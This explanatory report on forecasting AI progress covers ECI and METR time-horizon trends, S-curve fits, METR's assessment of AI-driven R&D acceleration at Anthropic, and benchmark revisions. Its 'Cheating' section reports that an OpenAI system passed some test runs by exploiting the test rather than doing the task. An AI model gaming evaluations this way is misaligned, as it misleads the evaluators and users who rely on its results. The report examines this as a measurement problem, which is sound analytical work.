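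A ranking based on so few releases might depend on one of them. To test this, the researchers dropped each observation in turn (or blocks of 10% for daily data) and checked whether another curve overtook the winner. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of cases joined the set of best performers. This standard is lenient, because with 20 or fewer releases a curve needs only one reversal to qualify. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate and doesn't claim it is a formal statistical test.

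They also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of what counts as a data point can make progress appear to accelerate. For example, a fit that counts every release gives more weight to months when companies release small upgrades more often. One version avoids this by drawing a line between successive records and using the line's value for each day. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

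Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

The researchers chose in 2026 to separate reasoning models from other models, already knowing that the distinction had mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The test therefore supports the split as a description of what happened, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have used the split to make a forecast. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise, because over the same few months developers began to use much more computation when running their systems and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards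 a system for successful answers. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't pin down a growth rate. A six-month test has little power to tell a one-off step from a continuing acceleration. Suppose the ECI's pace, now 15.5 points a year, is rising by 4 points a year every year, which would also take it from about 8 to about 16 in two years. After six months, this curve is only half a point above a straight line. But the straight line would reach a milestone 60 points away in 3.9 years, and the curve would reach it in 2.8. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint.

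### Could the tests have changed instead?

A shared measurement artefact could make all three measures show an acceleration at once, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Each measure uses test results to place systems on a scale, and assumes that scores on every test rise with capability along the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. From 2024 on, benchmark developers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. If these tests separate recent systems more sharply than the measures allow for, steady progress will look like acceleration. Reasoning models would benefit most, because their developers trained them for this kind of problem.

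Something similar could happen within METR's suite, which combines very short tasks with long ones. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 97% per step it completes 54%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady gains in reliability on single steps could therefore produce faster growth in time horizons once the tasks get long. In that case, people who want long tasks done would benefit from the faster growth, but it wouldn't show that research sped up.

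WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fixed format, shows no acceleration, which fits this account. The result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training hasn't focused on problems that allow so few attempts and no tools. But the test could easily have missed a real break, because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The best direct evidence that the speed-up in METR's series isn't an artefact comes from tasks 2 to 30 minutes long. Nguyen and Fithian found that, within this range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. On METR's original suite, the best systems passed through the range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30. Horizons should therefore have grown unusually fast before October 2024 and more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI instead found a 40%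 acceleration starting that month. The comparison isn't perfect, since Nguyen and Fithian used METR's enlarged suite, but it suggests that uneven task difficulty hid some of the speed-up instead of creating it.

Ho and colleagues partly answered this question for the ECI by testing whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks inflates scores. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any leading AI company had published a result on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each system's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

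Even if the whole 0.12 were an artefact, it would explain only about a quarter of the break. In the same paper's units, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year in April 2024, which adds about 0.45 units by GPT-5's release in August 2025. But the comparison only covers new benchmarks, so it can't rule out that new benchmarks in general stretch the scale relative to old ones. A long-running test with unchanged questions would settle this if it were easy enough to measure GPT-4 and hard enough to measure GPT-5, but very few benchmarks cover that range.

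AI progress in programming and mathematics probably really did speed up. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks, so forecasters have less reason to use the faster trend for milestones that involve those tasks.

### What a forecaster could have known at the time

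The bend is easy to see in 2026, with almost two years of data after it, but it would have been much harder to spot as it happened. Judging by the published scores and the quality of the fit, frontier systems typically lie a little over 3 points from the ECI's bent trend line. The old and new trends diverge by 7.1 points a year, so a system on the new trend would have been above the old one by that typical distance after about five months, and by twice that distance after about eleven, in March 2025. Most of the scatter comes from the oldest systems, so a forecaster who relied only on recent scores might have noticed the bend sooner, but would also have known less about where the old trend was heading.

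Kwa and colleagues published their tentative fit for 2024 onwards at about that point, in March 2025. It had a doubling time of about three and a half months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had then doubled every 207 days, as in their main fit, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached 140 minutes nine months later. Doubling every three and a half months would have taken it to about 330. Its measured horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, much closer to the faster trend, which they distrusted. Their caution was still reasonable, because the interval around that measurement runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes and contains both predictions.

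Ho and colleagues tested a forecast from an even less favourable starting point, the autumn of 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. They fitted a line to frontier capability up to that date and extended it over the next year. The line was slightly too low, and every system that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They chose the date to be close to a worst case, so the small miss is mildly reassuring for anyone making forecasts a year ahead. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the forecast missed by more because the earlier trend was slower.

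Their exercise is also easier than the real task would have been. Seventeen of the paper's roughly forty benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Terminal Bench, came out after September 2024, so nobody could have calculated the same scores then.

The paper also examines how quickly an alarm could detect a new acceleration. The researchers simulated a decade of AI progress with a known change of pace. In a typical run, they generated 600 systems and 30 benchmarks, tested each system on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made capability grow twice as fast from 2027 on. They then estimated capability from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the best systems, and raised an alarm if the slope had increased by more than a set factor.

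With moderate noise, the alarm went off two to three months after the pace of progress doubled across all systems. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The alarm also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions, so it is weak evidence of acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that the pace has recently doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that probability to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation and suggest that established techniques for monitoring a series over time would do better.

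When run on the real data, the method found the break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just under the alarm threshold of 2. Although the method raises false alarms more than a third of the time, it would have raised no alarm for the one acceleration that most analysts now accept, even with data running well into 2025. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it, but with more false alarms.

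### An S-curve that had already turned

None of the eight curves in the April study levels off, so the comparison couldn't have favoured a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support one about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

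h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function from the time-horizon model, and γ is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point, when growth in minutes per month peaks, is 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that the inflection point in their own S-curve fit was far in the future.

An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 that July. The fitted curve typically misses the data by about 5 minutes, so it must pass near 100 minutes at its inflection point in June and level off near 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

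The S-curve's close fit is less impressive than it looks. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but both figures are in squared minutes, and METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons. In squared minutes, a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 900 times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4. An S-curve that levels off near 200 minutes and matches the horizons of 2024 and 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under one minute. METR measured about five minutes, but an error of that size adds little to the mean squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

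The single S-curve also conflicts with the evidence for a speed-up. Its logarithm grows at a rate of δ₁ × (1 − h/γ), which falls as h rises, so from the start each doubling takes longer than the one before. By the inflection point, doublings take twice as long as they did at the start. If doublings got faster in 2024, no single S-curve can describe the whole series.

Their second model avoids this problem by separating two technologies:

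h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The function b describes the underlying language model, and r describes reasoning and is zero for systems that don't use it. Both are S-curves. Progress on the underlying model reaches its inflection point in November 2024, just after reasoning arrives. Reasoning then raises the total until reasoning reaches its own inflection point on 6 June 2026. The two components multiply because, in this account, reasoning is useless without a strong underlying model.

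Ge and colleagues also prove that if many such technologies arrive at regular intervals, the product of their S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another flattens, and finally levels off. On this view, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs, and it stops when they do. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for multiplying the components instead of adding them, and the fitted model has many parameters for only 15 systems.

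Later estimates exceeded the single S-curve's ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last system in the dataset, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, well above the ceiling, though the interval was wide enough to include it. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. Part of that increase may come from METR's enlarged task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by the same factor still gives 7.7 hours. By May, METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, meaning that AI could complete tasks nearly as long as the ceiling four times out of five.

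The two-part model has not had the same test. Its projections stay close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flatten. Opus 4.6 exceeded both projections. Extending a 207-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of only about three hours for February 2026. Testing the plateau requires reliable measurements from the second half of 2026, when the best systems had reached task lengths that METR's January suite can't measure well.

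Ge and colleagues considered both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. A later version, *Position*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the firmer claim in its title that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially". METR's results for 2026 make that claim harder to defend for time horizons. They don't undermine the argument about breakthroughs, because it doesn't depend on where the first S-curve levelled off. Forecasters who extend the trend since 2019 assume that advances as useful as reasoning will keep arriving regularly, while those who extend only the trend since 2024 assume that reasoning itself can still deliver large gains.

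## Did the pace change again after October 2025?

Most analysts now accept that AI progress sped up in 2024. In November 2026, METR reported signs of a second break, at Anthropic, beginning around October 2025. People still disagree about whether the slope of measured capability changed then, whether any change was industry-wide or limited to one company, and what caused it. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others.

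The claimed break would nearly halve the forecast time to a milestone. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. The trend the company fitted to its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. A milestone 30 points away would take 2.2 years at that pace, but 1.2 years at 1.9 times that pace, METR's central estimate of the speedup.

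### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

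According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and lines of code. The investigators also read internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously and interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement is the slope of the AECI, which METR estimates has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as it was before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

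That interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. At 1.1x, the pace would have barely changed. METR's overall figure of about 2x, with its range of 1.3x to 3x, compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR had reason to doubt beforehand that progress had accelerated markedly. New ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so such an acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff changed their estimates to near 2x, though they still disagreed among themselves.

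The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note that METR says progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

### One jump or a steeper slope?

Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump instead of a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the 13.6-point line. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but weaker release, scored only 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter.

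The jump looked large at the time. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, estimated that it was equivalent to 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in the two months after Opus 4.6, which would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's January task suite can't reliably measure horizons that long.

Before METR's report, Todd gave several reasons for caution about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. One data point has little effect on the best-guess trend, and the result might be a fluke. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring forward gains from later models and couldn't be repeated at the same rate. Mythos's price was about five times its predecessor's, which he took as a hint that the model was also about five times larger.

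A jump and a steeper slope predict nearly the same score in April 2026 but very different scores by October. The table shows both predictions, calculated from the old pace of 13.6 points a year.

| Reading | Points above old line, April 2026 | Points above old line, October 2026 | Average pace, October 2025 to April 2026 | Average pace, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 5.8 points, then the old pace | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.9x | 1.4x |
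| 1.9 times the old pace from October 2025 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9x | 1.9x |

Unreleased models can distinguish between the two readings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

Adding these later models raised the estimate, whereas a return to the old pace after Mythos should have lowered it towards 1.4x. Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

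This evidence favours a steeper slope at Anthropic, but it is thin because it depends on a handful of models that finished training within about four months. Outsiders can't run those models to confirm the scores. If Anthropic had tuned them more heavily for the kinds of test in the index, their scores would lie above the old trend line without a matching gain in usefulness.

The choice of dates can also distort the slope. A public model has a release date, which comes some time after its training ends, but an unreleased model has only internal dates. If an analyst dated the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, and releases came two months after training ended, progress that appeared to take 12 months would really have taken 14. An apparent speed-up of 1.9x would then be 1.6x. Any fit that combines public and unreleased models therefore has to date both the same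 way.

### Anthropic or the whole industry?

The public ECI shows no second break. Its record score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had estimated 15.5 points a year after the 2024 break, and its fit to data through September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

If progress across the industry had sped up by 1.9x in October 2025, the record would have reached about 180 by September 2026, or about 175 if companies took four months to release each improvement. The public scores are therefore decent evidence against such a speed-up. They are weaker evidence against one that began in the summer of 2026, because the models involved might still be unreleased.

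They also can't rule out a speed-up at Anthropic, because the public record tracks only the best system across all companies. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before, but this won't affect the record until it takes the lead. Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might just have caught up.

Some of Anthropic's faster progress could be catching up with the public frontier. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace is about 26 points a year, roughly 10 more than the public frontier gained. For catching up to explain all of the extra 10 points, Anthropic would have had to start the year about 10 points behind, or eight months at the frontier's pace. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company was at most two months ahead at the end of 2025. If Anthropic was the leader or the closest rival, catching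 up explains only a small part of the extra gain. The rest would have to come from progress in models the public index doesn't cover, or from differences between the two indices.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's own estimate of the break also fell, from 1.9x to 1.4x, when it included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was progressing, which would make 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores exaggerate their earlier progress and 1.4x is too low for Anthropic.

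METR lists an unusually slow start among the main reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was below what it could have sustained, part of the 1.9x is a return to a normal rate, and forecasters shouldn't expect a further doubling. For industry-wide forecasts, 1.4x is probably the better starting point, though judging by the public ECI, even this may be too high. Data from OpenAI and Google on their real internal work also suggest slower progress.

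### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that growth in training compute didn't speed up enough to explain the acceleration, though compute still contributes to progress. This bears on Todd's suspicion about Mythos, because one unusually large training run would show up in Anthropic's compute records, which METR saw.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to greater inputs. Their explanation is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if the inputs that grew include researchers, data or computing power for experiments. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

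If AI's share were 50% instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.4x instead of 1.7x. The split matters for forecasts mainly because it affects whether the speed-up lasts. A company can't keep doubling its growth in staff or experiment compute for long, so a speed-up from those sources should fade. But if AI is causing the speed-up, each better model can speed up research on the next one, and the pace could keep rising.

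In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with METR's figure of about 2x, which covers progress from all causes. METR's 80% guess also puts AI's own contribution below 2x. The card's estimate of at least 1.5x, which Mowshowitz cites, fits METR's numbers too.

The August documents conflict more directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public Risk Report, in which Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but didn't yet double its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading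 indicators in the private version.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Forecasters can treat 1.97x and 2x as the same estimate because the uncertainty runs from 1.3x to 3x. The difference matters only for Anthropic's safety policy, which attaches consequences to 2x.

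*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes that policy's test for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the change must plausibly come from AI instead of from compute or other inputs. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. If Imas and Garicano are right about inputs, the condition that the change comes from AI is in doubt even if progress is twice as fast.

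### Can the reported speed-up of researchers explain it?

Cotra also works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double overall progress. If growth in training compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. With the even split between algorithms and compute that the AI 2027 simulation assumed, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

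Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in algorithmic progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra estimates that about 10 times as much labour is needed, a figure she calls very uncertain.

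In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her 10x figure. But Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

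Even an accurate 12x would leave the overall speed-up uncertain. Suppose research output rises with labour to the power α, as in Kwa's simplified timelines model, and algorithms account for half of progress. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, 12 times the labour gives these results:

| α | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, about the bottom of Kwa's range | 1.3x | 1.1x |
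| 0.35, about the top of Kwa's range | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 0.50, Cotra's assumption | 3.5x | 2.2x |

The polls are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to more than a doubling of pace. Someone who already believes that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace can reasonably conclude that labour matters more than Kwa assumed, but can't then use the polls as independent confirmation of the doubling.

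Because easy ideas run out, as Cotra points out, holding a faster pace takes ever more research effort, while human staff grow at about the old rate. So the longer the faster pace lasts without faster growth in compute, the more likely it is that AI supplies the extra effort, even if something else started the acceleration. This fits METR's view that AI's share has grown since late 2025. The inference depends on data about experiment compute and headcount that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

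### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

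The public version therefore supports some of the conclusions much better than others. It includes the AECI estimate, its interval and how it changes with the choice of models. Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

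The redacted evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic published it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have little basis for the 80% figure beyond METR's judgement. That judgement deserves some weight, because METR had unusual access and its staff began with reasons to doubt a large acceleration, but a forecaster shouldn't enter 80% into a model as if it were a measurement.

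Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report within weeks analyzing its pace and where it stands against its safety policy.

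Anthropic could narrow the dispute without revealing any research methods. Publishing yearly growth rates for headcount and experiment compute would show how much of the apparent change in pace Imas and Garicano's preferred explanation could account for. Publishing the same models' scores on the public ECI would show whether the AECI exaggerates recent gains.

Later models will also test the slope. If Anthropic keeps improving at 1.9 times its old pace, its best model in April 2027 should be about 18 AECI points above the old trend line. If the pace returned to the old rate in October 2026, the gap should stay near 12 points. If Anthropic releases those models, Epoch AI could score them too, and the dispute over the slope would no longer depend on Anthropic's own index.

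## What happens to a forecast when its benchmark changes or stops measuring?

Part of the difference in pace between Anthropic's internal index and the public ECI may come from the indices themselves. Forecasters face a similar problem whenever a developer revises a benchmark. The series keeps its name, but scores from before and after the revision may not be comparable, and forecasters can't distinguish a change in the test from a change in AI just by fitting a curve to the scores.

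### Converting old scores into new ones

To join two versions of a benchmark, an analyst runs the same AI systems on both and fits a line, a procedure known as linking:

new score = a + b × old score

If the slope b is 1, the new version shifts every score by a, and progress looks as fast as before. Any other slope stretches or compresses the gaps between systems. With b at 1.2, steady progress looks 20% faster on the new version.

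For time horizons, the scores in this equation are base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling. The equation divides the doubling time by the slope, b. When b is 1, the doubling time stays the same and every horizon is multiplied by the same factor.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the slope b between METR's original and enlarged task suites from seven systems that METR had measured on both. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, the original suite's doubling time of 165 days since 2023 becomes 137 days on the enlarged suite. METR's refit gave 131 days.

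Mixing the two versions can also create a false jump. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, or 0.63 doublings, when METR enlarged the suite. A forecaster who used the old values up to GPT-5 and the new ones afterwards would count progress that never happened, equal to about three and a half months at the old doubling time.

Seven systems are very few for estimating a slope, and the lower end of Costa's interval is close to 1. He calculates that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems, preferably spread across the whole range of old scores. His regression also treats the old horizons as exact, and errors in them would normally pull the estimated slope down.

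The slope also depends on the scale the analyst chooses for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a successor with different questions and answer options. The slope was 1.31 in percentages and 0.98 on the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)).

The slope relating scores on a new test to scores on an old one can depend on the scale used. Suppose two systems score 70% and 85% on the old test, and 46% and 68% on its successor. The gap between them grows from 15 points to 22, so the slope in percentages is about 1.5. On the logit scale, both systems drop by about 1, so the slope is about 1. The ECI depends on a similar choice, because its S-shaped curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents.

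### What the public record can support

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, partly by relating capability to training compute, but concluded that the records couldn't support such forecasts without strong assumptions. His audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

Most of the gaps in the data depend on who made the system. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A forecaster can't assume that the systems with missing data resemble the others, because they include the leading companies' newest. Simulations that convert effective compute into time horizons therefore have few public data points to check the conversion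 against.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and scoring methods, so a fault in either can affect all of them. Adding more such results narrows a fitted interval but doesn't remove the fault.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the sample partly to suit the compute analysis, so the 73% describes his record and may not apply to the field. A record that included all the benchmark scores behind the ECI would look much less dependent on METR. His selection is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both measurements, because companies can keep their training compute secret whichever systems an outsider samples.

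### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's software correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20% without changing any tasks. A forecaster who applies the correction to only part of the series will misjudge the pace. Comparing Opus 4.6's corrected horizon with Opus 4.5's uncorrected one implies a doubling every 62 days between the two releases, while corrected figures for both imply 56 days. That difference comes entirely from the software, though two releases can't establish a trend.

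A shortage of long tasks causes much larger errors. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can't put an upper limit on a system's horizon without tasks the system can't do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the suite. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

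The logistic curve behind METR's horizons shows how little information a task suite gives about systems near the top of its range. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long should pass 64% of eight-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks, which are about the longest in METR's January suite. Doubling its horizon to 32 hours raises those rates by only 12 and 15 percentage points.

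METR included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so chance in which tasks it picked can easily move the average success rate by 9 points. That equals about two-thirds of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Above 16 hours, a real acceleration can therefore look the same as a set of tasks that happened to be easier for the model.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the suite's limit only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. A stricter threshold keeps the suite useful for longer. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches 16 hours about 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about nine months later at a four-month doubling time. But very strict thresholds require tasks with almost no mistakes. If mistakes make 5% of a suite's tasks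 impossible, no system can pass 99% of the tasks at every length.

METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, whose title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with about four months on METR's original chart.

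These second-hand figures are weak evidence that AI progress has accelerated further. If the new suite stretches the old scale by a slope of 1.11, a four-month doubling time becomes 3.6 months with no change in the pace of AI progress. Costa estimated a larger slope for the previous revision, but the next one may not have stretched the scale in the same direction.

The human times for the added tasks are also less certain, and Newsroom America describes them as estimates. Timing people on month-long tasks would be extremely expensive, since 15 attempts would take about as many hours as the more than 800 attempts behind METR's original suite. If METR's estimates were double the true times for the longest tasks and correct for the shorter ones, the newest systems would gain up to one extra doubling, which would appear as faster progress on a trend line.

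### Cheating

Even if a benchmark has enough long tasks, the measured horizon depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the system cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

Cheating here means getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Counting such a run as a success gives a higher horizon than counting it as a failure. An analyst can also discard the run, but that leaves less evidence about the task, which is often one of the few long ones.

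The choice can move the forecast date by more than a year. With a doubling time of four months, a system with a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026 is almost 16 months from a horizon of one work month (167 hours). A system at 71 hours is five months away, and one above 270 hours has already passed the milestone. No plausible error in the doubling time would change the date as much over so short a period.

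How to score cheating depends on the milestone. A forecast about useful work should count it as failure, because a run that passes the test by cheating doesn't give an employer working software. A forecast about what the system is capable of is harder to score, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have finished the task properly. Changes in cheating can also look like changes in capability. If a developer trains its next system to cheat less, a horizon that counts cheating as success could fall even though the system has become more useful.

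### When the questions change

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics benchmark, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In the corrected version, published in June 2026, the hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50. A 2025 forecast of the best score on that tier at the end of 2026 therefore concerns a test that has since changed.

Suppose 15 of the original 50 problems had wrong answers in the key. A system that solved every problem correctly would score 70% on the old version and 100% on the corrected one. If a forecast said that some system would pass 80% by a given date, that score could be impossible to reach on the old version and easy to reach on the new one. Whoever settles the question has to choose a version, and that choice may decide whether the forecaster was right.

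The analyst could score all systems on only the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged. If Epoch AI kept the old systems' answers to individual problems, this avoids rerunning those systems on the new version. But the unchanged problems may be easier or harder than the rest, and a smaller set gives noisier scores. For a forecast made before the revision, the comparison can show whether AI improved as the forecaster expected, but it doesn't settle the exact question the forecaster answered.

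### From benchmark tasks to real work

Companies' records of their own AI use offer a check on whether benchmark horizons describe real work. In November 2026, Naam used them in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also projected horizons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. These projections were 33 times as long for OpenAI, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours.

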